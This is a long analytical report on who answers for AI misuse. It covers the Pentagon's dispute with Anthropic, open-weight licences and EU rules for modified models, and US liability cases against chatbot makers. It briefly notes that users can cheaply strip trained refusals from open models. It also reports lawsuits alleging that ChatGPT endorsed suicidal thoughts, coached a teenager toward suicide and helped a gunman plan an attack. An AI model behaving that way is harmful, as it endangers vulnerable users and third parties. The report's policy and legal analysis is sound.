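Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that the press later published. He had just lost the department's business to a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

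Government records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Asking for low refusal rates goes further than asking for a lawful-use clause, because it concerns the model's training as well as the customer's promises. A customer that obtained both would have removed the two guardrails that still work when the developer can't see any traffic. The request doesn't prove that OpenAI delivered such a model.

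Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's deals with other AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. OpenAI's public usage policy requires its approval for national security uses, but a negotiated contract can make that approval as broad as the parties like. Toh and Mullins also found it unclear, eight months after the designation, whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude. One developer's refusal can therefore delay a government and leave it with a worse model, even when competitors are willing to sell.

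### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow?

The main argument for a lawful-use clause is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but suppliers are not elected. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief in Washington supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court's majority took a similar view, concluding that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

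A supplier's veto could also endanger an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander under attack may not have time for a phone call. Even if no call is required, an officer who is unsure whether a contract covers an operation may hesitate or switch to a worse tool.

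The best reply is that declining to sell something is different from vetoing its use. Anthropic could not stop a model once it was deployed, acknowledged that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Voters also need to know what the government does to hold it accountable, which is difficult when the work is classified. But this reply is much less convincing once a military depends on a model. More than three months after the designation, the department had completed only about two-thirds of its transition, and that is a long time during a war to rely on a supplier whose terms it rejects.

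The first argument against the clause is that the law may not have caught up with the technology. Amodei told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, suppose a rule lets officials read whatever people post in public. When each analyst could read only a few hundred posts a day, the shortage of analysts protected most people's privacy. A model that can read everyone's posts and combine them into profiles removes that protection, even if the rule stays the same. A lawful-use clause would permit this immediately, and it would permit more if the government later adopted a broader view of what is lawful.

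Supporters of the clause can answer that Congress should fix an outdated law. A contract is a poor substitute for legislation, because it binds one customer of one company and stops applying when the customer changes supplier. It also has no effect on other countries' armed forces, which only international rules could bind. This is true, but it doesn't give a company a reason to help with the surveillance in the meantime. A restriction that only delays a harmful practice may still give Congress time to act.

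The second argument is that developers know where their models fail. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet reliably carry out autonomous warfare, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei attributed the restrictions to the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not to doubts about the department's military expertise.

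The department can reply that it has knowledge Anthropic lacks. It knows the weapon, the target and the rules of engagement, and it tests each version of Claude on prompts that imitate real tasks. A developer could also warn the customer about a weakness and let the customer decide what to do. That might be enough for a customer that takes warnings seriously, but a supplier that expects people to die if its product fails has good reason to want more than a warning.

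The reliability argument would support a ban on autonomous weapons only until a model became reliable enough for the task, so better engineering might eventually justify Anthropic dropping that restriction. The surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model makes it cheaper to watch everyone, so Anthropic could justify dropping its surveillance restriction only if the law improved.

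## Models whose weights are public or have been modified

Anthropic could not see what the US Department of War did with Claude, but it knew its customer, had a signed contract and could refuse to supply the next version. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these advantages. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer cannot suspend their account, read their logs or recall the model. Users can also remove a model's trained guardrails at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities, as Williams, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025).

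Public weights also limit what the guardrails on other models can achieve. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and in late September Anthropic argued that it posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making this argument. But open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A filter that stops Claude from helping a hacker may therefore delay the hacker by only a few months, until a model without a filter can give similar help.

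### Licences that restrict use

A developer can still attach a licence to the weights it publishes. Traditional open-source licences such as MIT and Apache let people use software for any purpose, provided they keep the licence text and credits when they share it. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) add bans on particular uses, such as surveillance or generating misinformation. Anyone who builds on a model under such a licence usually has to impose the same bans on the next user.

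Meta's licence for its Llama models also comes with an acceptable use policy that forbids certain high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley note that Meta pointed to this policy in 2024 when a US agency asked about the risks of open models. The licence has commercial limits too. Toscano (2025), in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, compares it to the licence for Alibaba's Qwen models, which restricts products with over 100 million active users, and adds that the terms for Llama 4 bar use in the EU. The DeepSeek and Grok licences include acceptable use policies, often on separate web pages that the companies can change, so someone who downloaded a model last year may not know which rules apply.

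Most shared models have no such restrictions. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* reports on a scan of about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Almost 70% had no licence at all. Among the rest, Apache was the most common licence, followed by MIT and the RAIL family. More than two thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which rejects licences that limit what people may use software for. The scan counted every model equally, regardless of how widely it was used, so it shows little about the models people use most.

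### Whether anyone owns the weights

An open-source licence gets its legal force from copyright. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who copies without meeting them is infringing. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this works for model weights, because they think US copyright probably doesn't cover weights. An automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. People choose the training data and methods but not the individual numbers, so weights may lack a human author, just as outputs do. Copyright also excludes procedures, and weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn an input into an output.

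A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote. The developer could also call the weights a compilation of its training data, but the United States has no separate right in databases, the developer usually doesn't own the data, and collecting whatever is on the internet involves little creativity. Henderson and Lemley present their view as a prediction, not settled law. Other scholars have raised similar doubts under Canadian and EU law.

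If they are right, the developer has at most a contract with whoever accepted the licence. Open licences invite people to share the model, and researchers regularly upload copies or modified versions under different terms. Someone who downloads one of these copies has no agreement with the original developer. Developers are in a slightly better position with weights than with outputs because they can put a licence file in the same folder, but this can help only if the file stays with the model.

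### How often licence terms get lost

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from models to the software that uses them. They collected data on 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face, and 140,000 projects from GitHub, where programmers share code. They report that developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application.

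To find these steps, the team searched GitHub for Python files that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. It then analysed the code to confirm that each project loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models and 362,424 links between a model and a project. The team sorted the licences into categories, drew up a table of which ones conflict, and checked each link against it. It found conflicts in 128,568 links, or 35.5%. In 85% of these, the model had a licence written specially for machine learning and the project had a permissive one. The 35.5% is therefore a share of links, not projects, and it covers about 7,000 popular models, not 1.6 million.

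The result also depends heavily on the table of conflicts. The same links gave 3.2% with a table from the European Commission's licensing tool and 1.1% with one from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these tables miss many conflicts because they were designed for ordinary software and leave out bans on particular uses. That is a fair point, but their own table may count too many conflicts. A project can load a model with a line of code that fetches it from Hugging Face, where the original licence may still be shown. The project's permissive licence may then cover only its own code, and its author may never have distributed any weights.

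The 35.5% figure measures dropped licence clauses, not harmful use. It would include a recipe app that uses a Llama model and omits Meta's terms, but not a fraud ring that keeps the licence file in place. The figure does suggest that people who build on these projects will often never see the restrictions. Projects often seem to drop the terms through carelessness, since in 86.4% of the conflicts they could have complied by choosing a different licence.

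A second study by some of the same researchers, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache or BSD) and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Large organisations did no better, as only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent ones had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Even when models had both, only 5.75% of their links to applications preserved the notice.

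Permissive licences don't forbid harmful uses, so no safety rule was lost in these cases. But a ban on surveillance would have to be passed on in the same kind of file, and these files are mostly missing. The study covers only models whose training data the researchers could trace, and most models' training data is undisclosed. Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they are not lawyers, warn that people who reuse a model without the licence text may be infringing copyright. If Henderson and Lemley are right, copyright may not protect the weights, and the missing text matters mainly because people who reuse the model don't learn the rules.

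### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting it, but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The main sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original.

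Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold would be a third of that, or 3 × 10²⁴, so a company that retrained the model with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations would count as a provider, while one that used 2 × 10²⁴ would not. The new provider's documentation would have to cover only its own changes, such as the new training data.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the European Commission substitutes a threshold that depends on whether the original model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations do, and the model in the example is just under that level. For a model without systemic risk, the substitute threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is one-ninetieth of the ordinary threshold for the model in the example.

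| Operations used for the modification | Share of the original | Above the line if the modifier knows the original figure? | Above the line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²² | 0.1% | No | No |
| 9 × 10²² | 1% | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 22% | No | Yes |
| 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 39% | Yes | Yes |

Two companies that make the same small modification can therefore have different duties, depending on what each could find out about the original model.

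Most real modifications are small. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Yet most of the improvements in that research raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Some of the changes that matter most for safety also need little compute. People who adapt a model for an honest purpose can weaken its refusals by accident.

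The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the compute threshold was deliberately set high so that most developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The test is whether the change to a model is significant, and compute is only an indication of that. The Commission could perhaps argue that someone who uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous also becomes a new provider.

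The guidelines don't specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, interprets this omission to mean that the original developer remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the developer what they changed. Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to require reports, allow audits and recover any fines. This may work for commercial customers, but a developer that has published its weights doesn't know who most of the modifiers are. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites a concern that some modified models may be unregulated altogether.

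The guidelines don't specify whether companies should add up the compute used in several small modifications. For example, a company that makes four modifications of 1 × 10²⁴ operations each has used more than a third of the original compute in total. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

The EU rules also affect what developers put in their licences. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Commission accepts proportionate bans on dangerous uses in such a licence, but not limits based on the number of users. So some RAIL-style bans may be compatible with the exemption, but a rule that very large companies need a separate licence is not. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company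 becomes the provider. Toscano suspects the EU clause in Llama 4's terms was a response to the new regulations.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it makes models safer by letting more people study them. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) compares open-weight models to open-source software, whose security benefits when outsiders can look for flaws. The comparison is only partly convincing, because most users of open-source software want security fixes and install them, while a person who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to switch to a safer version.

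Open models usually cost less, and businesses can run them locally and adapt them. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for them is that they prevent power from becoming too concentrated. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more of them. Open models also make customers less dependent on suppliers, because customers can keep using a model they have downloaded, whereas they lost Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off.

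The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't withdraw the copies, even from criminals, if researchers later discover that the model can help someone make a weapon. New techniques may also make the model more capable after release, so earlier tests can underestimate the danger. Dario Amodei favours a more cautious approach than Huang. On Chinese distillation, though, Anthropic considers the state's backing far more important than the publication of the weights.

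Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Image models are the clearest exception. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2024 complaint in a California court that describes people modifying open models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Some of the most disturbing incidents have involved closed models, according to a Tech Policy Press article, which argues that developers should have to reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights.

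Any list of what a model could help criminals do will look alarming, even if they could do most of it without the model. In 2024 Kapoor and other researchers therefore proposed asking about marginal risk, which is the harm people can do with the model beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little marginal risk, because anyone can watch a video about it.

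How much risk an open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. The best closed models are more capable than GLM-5.3, but they have filters and their developers can ban users, so the fairer comparison is with the help a malicious person could actually get from them. If a new model is compared with earlier open models instead, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain attack succeeds 10% of the time with existing tools, and a regulator allows any release that raises this rate by no more than 2 percentage points. After five releases, the attack could succeed 20% of the time even though every release passed the test. The regulator could instead compare every release with the tools available on a fixed date, but it would then block releases that make no practical difference because a similar model is already public.

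Developers haven't agreed on when a model is safe enough to publish. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 paper on open-weight AI, reports large differences between developers and countries and no commonly adopted standard. It proposes tiers of release, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Tiers let a developer start with hosted access, which it can still withdraw, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The delay achieves much less if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

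### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer that can't control a model after release can try to build in safeguards that are hard to remove, for example by training the model to resist harmful modification. Henderson and four colleagues published an early version of this approach in 2023 under the name "self-destructing models". They accepted that an attacker with unlimited resources and full access could always break the safeguard, and aimed to increase the resources needed to do so. Such methods are hard to evaluate. Another group that included Henderson later found that a safeguard that looked durable in its developers' tests could fail after small changes to those tests.

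A second approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The models resisted deliberate attempts to restore this knowledge more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The result is promising, but the models had only about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models. They could also still use dangerous information supplied in a request or by a search tool.

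Casper argues in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that developers already have methods that can meaningfully reduce the risks of open weights. The Centre for Future Generations also considers tamper resistance and unlearning promising, but wants society to become more resilient and developers to follow clear thresholds for open release. It warns that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models.

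Removing knowledge from a model is most practical when few honest users need that knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. The skills for hacking, the main concern about GLM-5.3, overlap with those for ordinary programming, so removing them would probably make the model much worse at writing and repairing code.

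## When existing law holds a developer liable for what a user does

A person who loses money or gets hurt because someone misused a model can sue the wrongdoer, but fraudsters and hackers often hide or can't pay. The developer is easier to find and usually has more money. The victim doesn't need a contract with the developer to sue it, because tort law, which compensates people for wrongs other than broken contracts, also covers harm to strangers. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Courts across the United States came to follow that decision.

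A claimant can argue that the developer was careless (negligence), that it supplied a defective product (product liability), or that it helped the user do wrong (secondary liability). Unlike the other two, secondary liability usually requires proof that the developer knew what the user was doing or wanted it to happen.

### Negligence when a criminal comes in between

To win in negligence, a claimant must prove four things:

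1. Duty: the developer owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. Breach: it took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
3. Causation: the lack of care led to the harm, and closely enough for the law to count it.
4. Damage: the claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

Someone who creates a risk generally owes a duty to the people it foreseeably endangers, but someone who only learns of a danger generally has no duty to act unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. Much of the current litigation depends on whether a developer created the risk or only learned of it.

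American judges sometimes explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if its burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the harm it would prevent times the size *L* of the loss:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a filter costs $3 million a year, counting the value of the honest requests it blocks, and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 0.6% to 0.1%. It prevents an average of $5 million in losses a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out would be careless. If it cut the chance only to 0.5%, it would prevent $1 million a year, less than it costs, and a reasonable developer could leave it out. Juries don't calculate like this, but the same comparison shows why ordinary email fraud makes a weak negligence case. When honest and dishonest requests have the same wording, a filter can stop the fraud only by refusing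 both, so its cost includes the value of all the honest emails.

Causation has two parts. First, the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This is hard to prove if the fraudster could have written the letter by hand or with a downloaded model. Second, the link between the carelessness and the harm must be close enough, which lawyers call proximate cause. Foreseeable misuse and intervening acts matter to this second part.

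Foreseeable misuse is wrongful use that a reasonable developer would have expected and could have guarded against. Nearly everything is foreseeable if the description is vague enough, so the outcome depends a lot on how specific a description the court requires. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers took an unlocked car with its keys inside from a garage in Ontario and crashed it, and the passenger suffered a serious brain injury. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed him no duty, because the evidence showed that someone might steal a car but not that a thief was likely to drive it dangerously. By similar reasoning, a developer may well expect some users to commit fraud without being able to foresee a particular kind of injury to a particular group of people.

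An intervening act is a later act by someone else that may break the legal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. Predictable carelessness usually doesn't break that link, but a deliberate crime often does. American courts recognise an exception, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. If the likelihood of that very crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, the crime does not excuse the defendant. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door after several burglaries can still be liable for the next one.

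A developer that gave the public a highly capable hacking model with no filters would have trouble arguing that a hack was unforeseeable, especially since developers' own usage policies list hacking among the things they expect people to try. A claimant would still have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented the attack.

Judges do limit this liability. When school districts sued social media companies over harm to students, a federal judge in California let most of the negligence claims continue but excluded some allegations because they involved "non-foreseeable intervening conduct" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*).

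People outside the law tend to overlook that the type of damage can be an obstacle to a negligence claim. Courts readily compensate injury, death and damaged property, but in negligence they are reluctant to make a defendant pay a stranger for purely financial loss, which is the only loss most victims of AI-written scams suffer.

### Is a chatbot a product, a service or speech?

Product liability can be easier for a claimant because it is often strict, which means the claimant must prove a defect but not carelessness or intent. A product has a design defect if its design is unreasonably dangerous, and in many US states the claimant must identify a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that users would not recognise. Bystanders as well as buyers can usually sue, and makers must plan for foreseeable misuse, such as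 people standing on a chair.

Claims over deliberate misuse have to rely mainly on defective design rather than failure to warn. A warning is useful to a parent who doesn't know that a chatbot may encourage a child's delusions, but it doesn't protect a fraudster's victim, because the fraudster would ignore it.

For product liability to apply, a court must first accept that there is a product. Services usually fall under negligence, and ideas have long been outside product liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to pick and eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots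 use them like a compass. A chatbot resembles both in some ways. The court added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

The leading AI decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

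The law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is partly right. A missing age check is a defect regardless of what the characters say. But a claim that a chatbot agrees too readily with suicidal users concerns both its design and its words, and many of the newer suits allege this.

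The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive a chatbot's words. Conway replied that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises her for this, and Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech and the real question is who is speaking. If higher courts agree with them, a legal claim about what a model wrote will much more closely resemble the mushroom case.

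Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 statute that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Liability* that an AI summary rewrites other people's words rather than just passing them on. The statute covers information from "another information content provider", a phrase that fits poorly with text the defendant's own model composed. OpenAI has nevertheless invoked Section 230 in at least one suicide case, according to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*.

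Claimants increasingly avoid the problem by suing over a product's design. Courts in New Mexico and California let design and consumer protection claims against Meta proceed, and the cases led to verdicts in March 2026. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that the insurer Nippon Life will use the same strategy in an Illinois suit that accuses OpenAI of practising law without authorisation.

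*Garcia* matters to developers that only supply a model because Conway also let a claim against Google continue. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI originated at Google and that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Makers of component parts can be liable for such participation. Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for their products. That worry seems to go further than the ruling, because a developer that sells access through a programming interface and never works on the customer's product has not taken part in the integration. The developer could still be liable if its model were defective.

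### Makers of general-purpose tools

Courts have long handled cases against sellers of dual-use tools, mostly in disputes unrelated to AI. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because some buyers used it to infringe copyright. The US Supreme Court held that selling a device does not make the seller liable if the device is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because many buyers recorded programmes just to watch them later. In 2005 the Court ruled against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, because it had actively encouraged people to infringe.

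*Cox v. Sony* (2026) narrowed this kind of liability further. Music companies had won a $1 billion jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated reports that they were downloading music illegally. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict in March. A provider is now liable for contributory infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

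In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting under a federal terrorism statute. The companies knew that the group used their platforms to recruit but had not done enough to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the terrorists like any other users and nothing tied their services closely enough to the attack. But the Court left room for a different result where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to terrorists would itself amount to helping with an attack.

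A 2005 statute protects American gun makers from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their products, but not if the maker knowingly broke a law on selling guns and so caused the harm. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico argued that this exception applied because the makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico because it had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers assisted, and because failing to police independent dealers did not amount to aiding their crimes.

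All these rulings favour developers, but they don't protect them as much as they may seem to, for several reasons.

Each of these cases concerns secondary liability under a federal statute. In a suit over negligence or a defective design, the plaintiff accuses the developer of its own wrong, usually under state law, and doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to help anyone. Ignoring reports of misuse can also have a different effect. Under *Cox*, an internet provider that ignores reports about a pirate isn't liable for contributory infringement, because it had no intent to infringe. But a developer that ignores reports about a violent user may be more likely to be liable for negligence, because the reports made the violence foreseeable.

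The gun makers also had a statute written for them, and it doesn't cover AI developers.

A model composes a new answer to each request, sometimes over months of conversation, so its developer is harder to call passive than an internet provider that carries whatever its customers send or the maker of a recorder that copies whatever is on television. In *Garcia*, Conway let an aiding-and-abetting claim against Google continue. She distinguished *Taamneh*, reasoning that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' specific needs.

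The cases apply best to an ordinary developer whose customer secretly uses an ordinary output to commit a crime. They would not help someone who removes an open model's refusals and advertises the result to scammers, because that is both inducement and a service tailored to crime. The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to directly help AI companies whose users generate material that infringes copyright.

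### What courts have decided about AI so far

Reports about these lawsuits often confuse complaints, procedural rulings and judgments. A complaint contains unproven allegations, a judgment decides who wins, and a procedural ruling decides how or whether a case may continue. For example, a judge who refuses to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true and decides only that they would be enough to support the claim if proved.

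| Case | Who was harmed | Decisions by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A user | Procedural: most claims could continue. The parties then settled |
| Twelve suits against OpenAI in California | Users and family members | Procedural: one court handles them together |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | A user who killed his mother and himself | Procedural: the federal case may run alongside a state one |
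| Stalking suit against OpenAI | A woman whom a user allegedly harassed | Interim order: the user's account stays blocked |
| Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI | People whom a user attacked | Procedural: most chat excerpts become public |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A customer of the deployer | Judgment: the airline pays |
| German case on Google's AI summaries | People affected by false summaries | Judgment: Google is liable |

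None of the American decisions in the table held a developer liable for what a user did. *Garcia* came closest to testing the question but ended in a settlement, as The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who's Actually Liable?* (2026) notes.

Most of the suits are about users who hurt themselves. Plaintiffs in the twelve coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In one case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine accuse ChatGPT of coaching him to kill himself. OpenAI's main defence is to dispute causation. It replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT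 Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both claims could be true without settling the case, since a vulnerable person may be the kind of user a careless design would harm.

*Lyons* has a counterpart in state court. Both suits arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. The federal suit, brought for his estate, concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, and the state suit concerns whether it contributed to her death, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Because his mother never typed anything into ChatGPT, the state suit raises more directly the question of how far a developer's duty extends beyond its users.

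Shootings have led to similar suits. In one, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 Florida State University attack that killed her husband. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The stalking case is unusual because the victim says she warned OpenAI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog that published extracts from her complaint, she named the user and told the company that he was generating clinical-looking reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. Her lawyer says OpenAI refused to act for months, while OpenAI says it suspended the user's account when it first learned of the situation. Within days of her suit, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the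 chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). If she can prove what she alleges, she avoids the two biggest problems with most misuse claims, because OpenAI would have known who was in danger and what the outputs were for.

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users that it could be dangerous. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. A claim about misleading marketing concerns what the company told the public, so it depends less on tracing one crime to one conversation. Bond also reports that Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting.

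Two decisions from outside the United States did hold companies liable, but neither involved wrongdoing by a user. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a grieving customer because its website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defence that users know not to trust AI blindly, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

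Under the German ruling, a model's words count as the company's own. This creates a serious legal risk for a company that publishes false statements about a person to everyone who searches for that person's name. The ruling matters much less when a user asks for an honest-sounding letter and then uses it to lie, because the user makes the wrongful statement.

### Must a developer that bans an account warn anyone?

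The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting raise the question of duty most directly. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account eight months before the shooting without telling the police, and the attacker then opened a second one. Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September, and the province of British Columbia sued on 21 September.

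The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but that executives concerned with public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was false and that politics played no part. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* reports that one complaint describes two rejected recommendations, while OpenAI says reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning".

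OpenAI has tried to end the suits with two arguments. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses are there and the province's public policy is at stake (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). In a motion that became public without most of its redactions on 7 December, it also argued that it had no legal duty to inform the police. It had filed that motion weeks earlier (IT之家, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). In an order of 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the quoted chats confidential, except for a few details such as instructions for making weapons. The order decided neither argument, so no court has yet held that a developer that bans a dangerous user must warn anyone.

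Both sides have to address the comparison with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. Nobody had warned her. California's Supreme Court held that the therapist's relationship with the patient created a duty to take reasonable care to protect her. OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn", which it says applies when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person.

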